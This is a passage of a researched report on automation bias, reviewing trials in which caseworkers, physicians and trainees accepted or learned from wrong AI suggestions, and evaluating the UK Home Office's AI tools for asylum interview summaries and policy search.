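The plateau begins at about the accuracy of a real tool. The chatbot that Nava Labs built for caseworkers answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, or between 76% and 82% when weighted to match the tests caseworkers took. When the researchers rewrote 89 questions without the answer options, as an adviser would type them, the chatbot got 76% right. One of the study's five authors works for Nava Labs.

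Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, given how good chatbots are likely to become, staff failing to use correct suggestions is a much larger problem than staff following wrong ones. Their figures support this if the aim is to maximise correct answers. With a chatbot that is 85% accurate, caseworkers answering 100 questions would get about 18 wrong despite a correct suggestion and about 12 wrong after an incorrect one. The second number falls as accuracy rises.

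An adviser who abandons a correct answer because of the chatbot leaves the client worse off than if the charity had never bought the tool, whereas one who ignores a correct suggestion often does not. Urging staff to trust the chatbot more would lead them to ignore fewer correct suggestions, but it would also persuade some of them to accept wrong suggestions they now resist.

### Doctors with time and other sources

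An AI tool's mistakes can also affect people who are free to check its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

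Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional references, both or neither. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the physicians' reasoning.

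Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both averages include the three cases that were the same for both groups. If the whole unadjusted difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those were about 23 points lower. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

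The physicians still resisted many of the errors. Those given flawed recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Even if they got every unaltered case right, they must have got at least 52% of the altered ones right, whereas the caseworkers got only 18.5% right after a wrong suggestion. The physicians may have known their subject better, and they could look things up or ignore ChatGPT. Some of the planted errors may also have been in the supporting evidence or next steps rather than the main diagnosis.

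The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make that comparison. Wrong recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline, while right ones made a correct decision about ten times as likely.

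### How often other staff catch mistakes

Results from other jobs vary widely. In one experiment, which resembles customer service, primary care physicians answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Many organisations rely on this kind of human check when they let a model write letters for staff to approve.

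In education, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When an AI system mislabelled an item, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. Both groups did significantly better on the same items without AI. The tutors' professional knowledge gave them only partial protection.

In other studies, staff caught about half or more of the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test in which 12 radiologists found an average of 62% of omissions in medical text, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. A careful reader could detect these missing words from the text alone. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside the AI's text found about half of the omissions. In the electrocardiogram research that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted only a quarter of the software's wrong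 readings.

The tasks and the errors differed, so these figures cannot be used to rank professions. But staff do seem to catch more errors when they can see that something is wrong without looking elsewhere. A missing word can make a sentence read oddly, and a doctor can compare a machine's reading of an electrocardiogram with the trace. When an AI draft tells a patient something plausible but false, or leaves out a warning, nothing in the text gives the doctor reason to doubt it, and the same is true of a wrong answer about gift income.

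Seeing the evidence doesn't always help people reject a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, with the whole image shown beside a suggestion from a supposed AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong.

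### Lack of knowledge, time or caution

Staff sometimes accept wrong answers because they do not know the right ones. This must be true of many hard questions in the caseworker trial, since unaided accuracy on them was no better than guessing, but it can't explain the easy questions. The control group got 75% of those right, and because the researchers assigned caseworkers at random, the rest probably knew about as much. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers who knew the answer may not have been confident enough to overrule the chatbot.

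In some jobs, experience helps staff resist wrong suggestions. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, and they lost much less accuracy than their junior colleagues. But years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores. One reason may be that caseworkers deal with a dozen or more benefit programmes, and four years as a generalist may not make anyone an expert on SNAP income rules. A long-serving adviser is therefore not necessarily a reliable check on an employer's tool.

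The trials give less support to lack of time as an explanation, though it is plausible at work. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could use other references, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Caseworkers spent a median of 37 or 38 seconds on each question whether or not they saw a chatbot suggestion. Those who saw one had more to read, so they may have spent less time thinking about the question itself. Neither trial tested the effect of time directly by randomly giving some people more of it than others.

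The effort needed to check an answer may matter more than the time available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify independently. An adviser with 15 minutes to spare might accept the tool's answer if checking it means searching a thousand-page manual, but check it if the relevant paragraph is on the screen.

A third possibility is that a run of correct answers lulls people into trusting the next one. Dratsch's team assumed this when they designed their experiment, so they made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. But all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether those suggestions made any difference.

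Studies that varied the order of right and wrong suggestions mostly count against this explanation. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes research in which the order did not affect physicians' tendency to accept later diagnostic suggestions. In the caseworker trial, agreement with the suggestions did not differ significantly between the beginning, middle and end of the test, or between stretches with many wrong suggestions and stretches with few.

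However, these participants apparently got no feedback on their answers, and people can learn whether to trust a tool only if they find out when it was right. Advisers at work sometimes do find out, when a supervisor corrects them or an application goes through. The relevant trust may also exist before the first question. The caseworkers thought that about 76% of the suggestions they had seen were correct, almost regardless of how many were. None of the three explanations accounts for all the results, but a general willingness to accept plausible advice, combined with the effort of checking it, fits more of them than lack of knowledge alone does.

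### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

Most trials with deliberately planted errors include far more of them than a good tool would make. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations given to one group were wrong, and in Dratsch's, 30% of the later suggestions were. Researchers do this because if only one answer in a hundred were wrong, they would need thousands of answers to measure anything. But staff who see an error once a month might be less alert than participants who see one every few minutes.

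Research on other tasks gives some reason to expect this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who classify images of white blood cells, where abnormal cells are rare. People looking for something rare answer "no" more often and miss more of the cases that matter. Their mistakes can also become correlated, because they are all used to the same low rate. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection when errors are rare.

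The caseworker trial found no such effect, but it could easily have missed one. Only 15 caseworkers saw a single wrong suggestion and 17 saw two, giving 49 responses to rare errors, all on the same three questions. With so few responses, an estimate of how often people accept a wrong suggestion has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points, so a difference of ten points could go unnoticed. The trial also lasted only 45 questions, so it can't show what happens to an adviser after six months of good answers.

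Even if staff miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a more accurate tool can still do less harm. Suppose one tool gives 20 wrong answers in every 100 and staff catch half of them, so 10 reach clients. A better tool gives 5 wrong answers, but staff have become complacent and catch one in ten, so four or five reach clients. Complacency reduces the benefit of the better tool, and the organisation would be mistaken to cancel a supervisor's approval on the assumption that staff still catch half of the errors.

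### Citations

The simulated chatbot gave no sources, whereas Nava's real one quotes the policy documents. A citation could make an answer easier to check, but it could also make a wrong answer look authoritative to someone who does not open it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both possibilities in a large experiment with clickable links, and notes that participants in an earlier study rarely clicked on source links.

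*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, reports that participants relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The review suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that sources also encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions, so they did not simply make people suspicious of everything.

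This evidence comes from an experiment in which people answered factual questions, and busy caseworkers may behave differently. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exact quotations from policy, but warn that these work only if staff have the time and motivation to read them. They also cite research in which citations increased people's stated trust in an answer, which would be a disadvantage if the answer were wrong and nobody opened the link. They have begun a further study on whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy.

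A citation also has to support the answer. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a public defender complained that citations from legal AI tools often do not. In the cash-gift case, a link to the real rule on charitable donations might even reassure the adviser, unless he read it closely enough to see that it does not cover relatives.

Withholding an AI assistant's answer is one way to make people read the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an assistant on people who judged whether statements were factually correct. Versions that showed the assistant's judgement helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. When the assistant showed only the evidence it had found, along with search results, people were more accurate than without the assistant if its hidden judgement was right, and no less accurate if it was wrong. The comparison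 covered only items on which the model was not very confident, where human judgement is most useful.

A retrieval assistant could do something similar by showing the three most relevant passages without writing an answer. This would lose some of the speed that organisations buy such tools for. It also wouldn't solve the problem of stale documents, which would look as convincing in the list of passages as they do in a citation.

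### Warnings and confidence signals

General warnings are easy to add but have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues report that medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes were about as likely to take its diagnostic advice as students who did not see it. This is unsurprising, since a notice that appears on every response does not show which answers to check.

Specific warnings look more promising. The same review describes research across three kinds of task in which people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. For a benefits tool, that could mean replacing "AI can make mistakes" with "This tool often confuses gifts from relatives with charitable donations". An organisation would need bench results for each topic to write such warnings, and would have to update them whenever the tool or the rules changed.

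Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate signal in their second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They again gave physicians six cases, with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. This trial had 72 physicians and used the newer ChatGPT-5.1. A control group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

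Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The physicians saw both signals together, so it is impossible to say whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light raised their scores. It is also unclear from an overall score whether they rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice or did both.

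The trial may have been a favourable test for the traffic light, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations and the three other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Different models are more likely to share naturally occurring errors, as Vals AI's benefits tests suggested. If all four models get a rule wrong, or all use the same outdated page, the light will be green beside a wrong answer, and an adviser who has learned to rely on it will have even less reason to check.

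Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which confidence scores failed to improve accuracy because people and the AI made similar mistakes. They also suggest a simpler precaution, which is for caseworkers to answer the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible at all, without a chatbot, by looking up the rule and citing it. Their trial did not test this. It would protect clients from the chatbot's mistakes on those questions, but caseworkers would also lose its help. On the hard questions in the trial, caseworkers without a chatbot were right only 22% of the time.

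## Experiments on what staff learn from a faulty tool

The caseworkers and physicians in those trials read a suggestion and answered the question it addressed. An employee who learns something wrong from a training assistant can repeat the mistake with every later customer, even after the tool is switched off. Similarly, correcting the software at ICE did not teach recruits the lessons they had missed.

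*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three ways AI can damage a person's abilities, using terms it credits to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is losing an ability, never-skilling is failing to develop it because the AI did the work, and mis-skilling is learning a distorted version of it from wrong output. *AI In Dental Education* says one sign of mis-skilling is that people keep repeating an AI's errors when they reason without it. Mis-skilling is the most direct route to indirect harm, because an adviser who learned the rule on gifts wrongly will answer with confidence, while one who never learned it may at least know to look it up.

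### An invented disease

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from images of tissue with 2,500 dark and light cells. They learned a simple rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and had to get at least five of six practice samples right before continuing.

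Some participants then saw a recommendation from a supposed AI above each image. It was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right about all the others. The images visibly contradicted the wrong recommendations, and people without the AI rarely made a mistake.

In one experiment, 199 online volunteers classified 60 samples, and about half of the volunteers had the AI's help. All of them then classified 25 more samples without it. In another, 197 volunteers classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the order varied between volunteers. The percentages below are error rates on the misleading samples only.

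| Participants | Order | Errors in the first part | Errors in the second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| 199 | No AI in either part | 6% | 5% |
| 197 | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 197 | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the first experiment, about half of the errors remained after the AI was gone. In the second, although the screen told participants that the AI was off, errors fell only from 37% to 33%, which was not statistically significant.

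Vicente and Matute favour the explanation that participants had learned a new criterion from the AI and extended it to new cases. If participants had only been slow to start looking carefully again, their errors should have faded as they went on, but in the second experiment they did not. Both groups also classified some evenly split samples, on which neither the rule nor the AI had given any guidance. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI put 58% of these in the category that matched its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not. An adviser who wrongly learned that a brother's gifts don't count might likewise start to ignore a friend's.

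This happened even though everyone had passed the practice test and so knew the right rule. Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not prevent it either. In the first experiment, 58% of the AI's users said they had noticed mistakes, as did 81% of participants in the second.

However, the participants were not professionals and were not responsible for real patients. They judged colours by eye, which is quite unlike remembering a rule about income. They were also nearly perfect without help, so the AI could worsen their performance but hardly improve it. Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but they measured this only over the next 25 or 40 samples and did not retest anyone a week later.

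### Warnings before the task

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the same researchers (Vicente and Matute, 2026) report three more experiments with the invented disease, this time looking for a way to prevent the effect. Participants classified 60 samples, with the AI's help in most groups, and then 25 without it. The AI misclassified 10 of the 60, again all of the same kind. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

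| Experiment | What participants read at the start | Errors in the first part | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 volunteers) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing about mistakes | 30% | 28% |
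| 3 (243 volunteers) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing about mistakes | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The warning, but they never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was "20% wrong" made fewer errors on average than people who read that it was "80% correct", although the two statements contain the same information. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate. This takes no extra effort, but the evidence for it is weak because the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the later part of the AI phase. Once the AI was off, the three groups no longer differed reliably.

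The general warning had a clearer effect in the second experiment, where it roughly halved the errors that remained after the AI was turned off. The third experiment repeated the test with an extra group who never used the AI. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned users got 32% of the misleading samples wrong, compared with 4% for the group who never used the AI.

Afterwards, warned users still made more errors on average than people who had never used the AI (15% against 6%), but the difference was no longer significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced what people carried over from the AI. That is plausible, but the difference between warned and unwarned users at that point (15% against 24%) was not significant either.

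People also need to know where a tool goes wrong. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that 22% of the recommendations were wrong. Their estimate was closer to the true figure of 17% than those of the other two groups, yet they made the most errors. A warning about samples with slightly more light cells might have worked better, but these experiments did not test one. The coloured signals beside individual recommendations may similarly have worked better for physicians.

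### What support agents remembered during outages

If people can learn mistakes from a tool, they should be able to learn good practice from it too. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a large business-software company. An AI tool read their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. With the tool, agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and the newest and least skilled agents gained the most.

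The tool sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents' chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool. If agents had only been copying its suggestions, they should have slowed to their old pace. Oddly, the improvement was bigger than the 10% to 15% when the tool was working, but the researchers say that the estimates are noisy and that customers may have had different problems during outages.

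The pattern over time is better evidence of learning. Agents who lost the tool a month after getting it were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were faster. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, while those who had often ignored them did not. Users who follow a tool closely would presumably also be the first to learn a wrong rule from it.

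Chat length doesn't show whether the customer got the right answer, since an agent who has learned the wrong refund rule can still finish a chat quickly. The researchers had no data on whether individual chats during outages solved the problem. Over the whole period, the share of chats that agents resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from no change. On average, then, there is no sign that errors spread, although resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly among the most skilled agents.

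A large randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba is another reason not to treat speed as a sign of accuracy. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to try again, the study's objective measure of quality.

Brynjolfsson's team also found signs that less skilled agents came to write more like highly skilled ones. The similarity between the two groups' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. This helps if the tool passes on the best agents' habits, but if one of its standard suggestions is wrong, agents would learn the same error and keep making it when the tool is off.

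### Better trainees with more similar mistakes

In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an imperfect AI as a teacher at a large Chinese hospital. In their first experiment, 336 medical trainees attended a lecture on lung cancer and a 25-minute workshop on ten real scans. For half of them, the workshop included an AI system that marked the suspicious spot on each scan, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements. The trainees then diagnosed 30 new scans, of which the AI would have diagnosed 25 correctly.

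Among those who diagnosed the new scans without help, trainees from the AI workshop got 71% right and the others 68%. The gain was larger in a second experiment with 240 other trainees. Those who had the AI for their first 15 scans got 88% of the next 15 right without it, compared with 78% for trainees who never had it.

So people can still learn well from a tool that is wrong one time in six. The results differ from Vicente and Matute's for several likely reasons. Diagnosing lung cancer is hard, so the trainees had much to learn, and the best of them won cash prizes. The AI was a real product, whereas Vicente and Matute had designed theirs to repeat one particular mistake. In both studies the evidence stayed on the screen, but most recruits don't see the evidence when a training assistant tells them a rule.

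He and colleagues also combined the trainees' answers into imaginary committees of three that decided by majority. Committees without any AI scored 5.1 percentage points lower than they would have if their members' errors had been unrelated. The gap was 6.4 points for trainees who had the AI only in the workshop, and 2.3 points for those who had it only while diagnosing. Learning from the same AI examples seems to have made trainees' mistakes slightly more alike. The workshop-only committees were still more accurate than those without AI (73% against 71%), so the hospital would have gained overall, but a second opinion would have added less than the individual scores suggested.

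### Tutors and simulated clients

Much of the research on AI as a tutor comes from schools and universities. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school mathematics students who used an unrestricted chatbot learned less than those who practised with a textbook and notes. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm, but learned no more than the textbook group. Such studies measure how much people learn, so a low score could mean either that they learned nothing or that they learned something false.

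*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines mistakes in AI feedback on statistics exams. Some were easy to spot, such as when the model brought birds and fish into a question about owners of dogs and cats. Others were convincing but wrong explanations, which the paper says "silently" introduce incorrect concepts into students' minds. Recruits are badly placed to catch the convincing kind because they don't yet know the material they are being trained in.

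A training assistant can also teach a bad habit without stating anything false. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, asked 94 novice counsellors to practise on patients played by a language model. About half also received AI feedback on their replies. Those who only practised became moderately less empathetic, by about half a standard deviation. Those who got feedback asked better questions, reflected more of what the patient had said, and ended up much more empathetic than the practice-only group.

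The simulated patients' reactions probably explain this. They were sceptical when a counsellor offered solutions too soon, so the counsellors did so less often. But the patients responded much the same whether or not a counsellor showed empathy, and the counsellors who had no feedback gradually stopped showing it. A simulated shopper who calmly accepts every refusal could similarly teach shop staff that refusing refunds causes no trouble. Checking the assistant's statements for accuracy would not reveal this problem.

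The study lasted 75 minutes and software scored the counsellors' replies, so it does not show how they went on to treat real people. No published study appears to have followed an error from a training assistant through an employee to a customer. Nobody seems to have measured how often training assistants make errors in ordinary workplaces, either. The argument that wrong lessons reach customers combines two separate findings. In Vicente and Matute's short experiments, people kept making an AI's errors, and the support agents went on serving real customers faster during outages that lasted a few hours at most.

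### Skills that fade or never form

A tool that is usually right can cause harm later if staff lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. He et al. review several studies of this problem. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding faults, especially if they had let the AI write the code. In another study, people who had used AI for reasoning and comprehension tasks did worse and were less willing to persist once they no longer had it. The decline occurred mainly among those who had asked for direct solutions.

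There is less evidence about experienced professionals at work. One study in the same review found that organisations that adopted clinical recommendation systems learned more slowly from experience, though the association may have other causes. Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper cites a case study of clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children. Their own decisions changed, apparently without them intending it. The case study is closer to real work than experiments with an invented disease, but the change in the clinicians' decisions doesn't necessarily mean they lost skill.

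*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that medical trainees should perhaps not use AI in patient care until they have basic competence, and that hospitals should monitor their skills over time. Independent practice would give trainees something to compare the AI's answers with. However, when the AI was turned on for the volunteers who had first classified 40 samples alone, their error rate on the misleading samples rose from 7% to 37%. Years of clinical training ought to protect people better than a few minutes of practice, but that experiment is a reason to test the assumption.

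### A wrong refund rule

Suppose an online shop gives customers 30 days to return goods, but its training assistant uses an outdated document that says 14. Ten recruits take the course. Each then works 35 hours a week and handles 2.4 chats an hour, the average in Brynjolfsson's study before agents had the AI tool, which makes 84 chats a week. If one chat in 40 is with a customer who wants a refund between day 15 and day 30, each recruit wrongly refuses an average of 2.1 customers a week, or 21 across all ten recruits.

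The shop discovers the mistake after eight weeks and corrects the page the same day. If half of the recruits go on applying the old rule for another eight weeks, the total is:

| Period | Recruits applying the wrong rule | Customers wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 8, before the correction | 10 | 168 |
| Weeks 9 to 16, after the correction | 5 | 84 |
| Total | | 252 |

The figure of one half is an assumption, loosely based on the share of errors that remained in Vicente and Matute's experiment with 199 volunteers. If the recruits had instead looked up the rule with a retrieval assistant every time, and the assistant had used the corrected page at once, the number would have stopped at 168.

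Such a mistake could plausibly go unnoticed for eight weeks. A supervisor who reviews four chats per employee each month, as the Medicare help line's contractor did with calls, would see eight of a recruit's chats in that time. The chance that none of them involves a refund between day 15 and day 30 is 82%. Across all ten recruits, the chance of seeing no such chat falls to 13%, but a supervisor who does see one will catch the mistake only if they know the right rule and don't check the answer against the same outdated page.

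Correcting the page helps only the people who read it again. A recruit who believes she knows the rule has no reason to reread it, and she won't learn of the correction from her daily work. If she consults the tool and it answers 30 days, she may realise that her training was wrong or decide that the tool is wrong. She may also have passed the old rule on to a newer colleague who never took the course.

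The shop therefore needs a record of who received the lesson, so that it can tell each of them that the 14-day rule was wrong, check that they now apply the right one, and contact the customers they refused. It would have to do the same if a human trainer had taught from the old page.

Refunds are a relatively easy case, because the terms are usually on the shop's website and an annoyed customer may quote them. A recruit who hears them quoted two or three times will probably look up the rule. The woman with the cash gift has no such page to consult, and may first learn that the advice was wrong when the agency asks for its money back.

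## What workplace pilots and staff surveys show

In the experiments with caseworkers and physicians, researchers planted the wrong answers, and no real client depended on the result. In a workplace pilot, an organisation lets some of its staff use a tool on real cases for a few weeks or months. Pilots of internal AI tools have mostly reported saved time and little harm. Most were poorly designed to detect harm, however, so their results offer limited reassurance.

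### Two tools for asylum decisions

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides whether people who seek asylum may stay in the country. Its decision-makers work from interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages and from the department's notes on conditions in each claimant's country. In 2024 the department piloted two internal AI tools for this work. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search is a retrieval assistant for the country notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results:

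| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

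The summaries cut the time spent on transcripts by 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Most respondents (77%) said a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. About six people (23%) were not fully confident in the information in the summary. Of those who used the policy search, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately.

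Reviewers used Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks, to check a sample of decisions by staff with and without each tool. They upheld similar proportions in both groups and did not link any of the faults they found to the summaries. The department concluded that neither tool appeared to have made decisions better or worse. It added that the pilots were small and that the offices might not be typical, because it had chosen them for their availability.

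### What the quality check could have missed

Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. This protected the claimants, but it also meant that decision-makers saw only summaries that a specialist had approved.

If a summary leaves out that police detained the claimant after a protest, the decision-maker might find the detention in the transcript, or might skim past it because the summary suggested that the claim was about something else. Decision-makers in the pilot would have faced this situation only if a specialist had missed the omission. The finding of no effect on quality therefore applies to summaries that specialists had already checked.

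The evaluation does not mention a similar filter for the policy search, so staff may have seen some wrong answers. The evaluation also gives no error rate for that tool. Users reported that 82% of their queries produced sufficient information and references, but a user who does not know the policy can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

The sample of decisions was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The evaluation doesn't give the sample's size, but the summary pilot logged only 429 cases. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that reviewers rated 51% of the department's routinely sampled asylum decisions satisfactory in the year to March 2025. With that baseline, even a review of all 429 cases would have had a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. If the specialists had let the faulty 9% of summaries through, and half of those had made an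 otherwise satisfactory decision unsatisfactory, quality would have fallen by about 4.5 points, and the pilot would probably still have reported no effect.

Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, also found reasons to doubt the quality checks. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the technical specialists' assessments, but some offices did not do so, and only 38% of these checks on decisions had a satisfactory result in the year to October 2025. Separately, the department's own reviewers found that 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum lacked sufficient evidence. Two groups with similar scores may therefore both have been poor. A reviewer who struggles to spot a badly reasoned decision is also unlikely to trace the error to a line missing from a summary.

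The department interviewed users to check for overreliance. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. They thought it could not, because the summaries did not replace any stage of the process. These answers are weak evidence, since people who rely too much on a tool often don't realise it. For example, the caseworkers in the Gosciak trial could not tell an accurate chatbot from a poor one.

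The time saving may be a sign of reliance. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved came from time staff had spent reviewing transcripts, and argues that the tool saves time only insofar as the summary replaces the record. That goes a little too far, because someone who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. Users did describe the summaries as a refresher. But the pilot didn't record which pages people read, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skipping pages.

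### From pilot to rollout

The department gave the policy search to all its asylum decision-makers by July 2025, and the summaries followed in April 2026. A week before the summaries launched, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, answered a question an MP had asked that month about error rates, repeating the 9% and 23% figures from the pilot. Norris (2026) also said in the answer, *Asylum*, that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods.

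A few days later, the department was also asked how it would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers. It did not plan to repeat the specialists' check of every summary, but Norris (2026), in another answer headed *Asylum*, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted. Staff could report errors in the policy search to a dedicated inbox, and the department was setting up the same arrangement for the summaries. The Home Office's *Asylum*, a further parliamentary answer, adds that the department logs every question put to the policy search and does not give claimants details of the tools.

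Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, argue that these safeguards are too weak because caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. Alsherif and Deen also argue that a human signature on the final decision is not enough when the tool has shaped what that person read first. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the department to suspend both tools. The group commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that using them is probably unlawful.

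Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports a higher error rate after the rollout than in the pilot. Illingworth gives the figures, which the department released under freedom of information law. Specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%). They then took a second look at 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30. If only those 30 count, the rate is about 15%, still well above the pilot's 9%.

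The two rates measure slightly different things. In the pilot, specialists could withdraw a summary for missing information. After the rollout, a summary failed if it was not useful for getting to know the case or scored badly for factual consistency. Specialists also scored whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for omissions could not by itself make a summary fail. The newer figure may therefore understate omissions, unless specialists counted seriously incomplete summaries as not useful. The comparison also assumes that specialists did not look for bad summaries when they picked the 203.

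Over four months, caseworkers across the country sent seven reports to the inbox for problems with the summaries, far fewer than the number of faults specialists found in a sample of 203. Caseworkers may not have noticed the faults, or they may have noticed them, relied on the transcript instead and not bothered to write in. The second would be much better for claimants, but the inbox can't show which is true.

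Nobody outside the department knows what share of summaries the specialists checked. Open Rights Group puts it at 0.3%. Illingworth gets a similar figure by comparing the 203 checks with the department's average monthly caseload, and acknowledges that this is an estimate. If many of those cases did not need a new summary, the true share is higher.

In late October the Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make all asylum decisions and said it would publish updated evaluations of the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The chief inspector's office had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing the following year's inspection topics, but would not confirm whether the tools were among them.

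### A supervisor before every answer

At Citizens Advice, a supervisor reads each of Caddy's answers before the adviser can use it, a check that the Home Office dropped. *Caddy* reports that supervisors in the randomised trial approved 80% of the answers without revision, and that an approved answer took about four minutes to arrive. Advisers had previously waited ten minutes, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. Those with access to Caddy were also 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's issue. This is a useful result, but an issue can look resolved when the advice is wrong, as it would have to the adviser in the cash-gift case.

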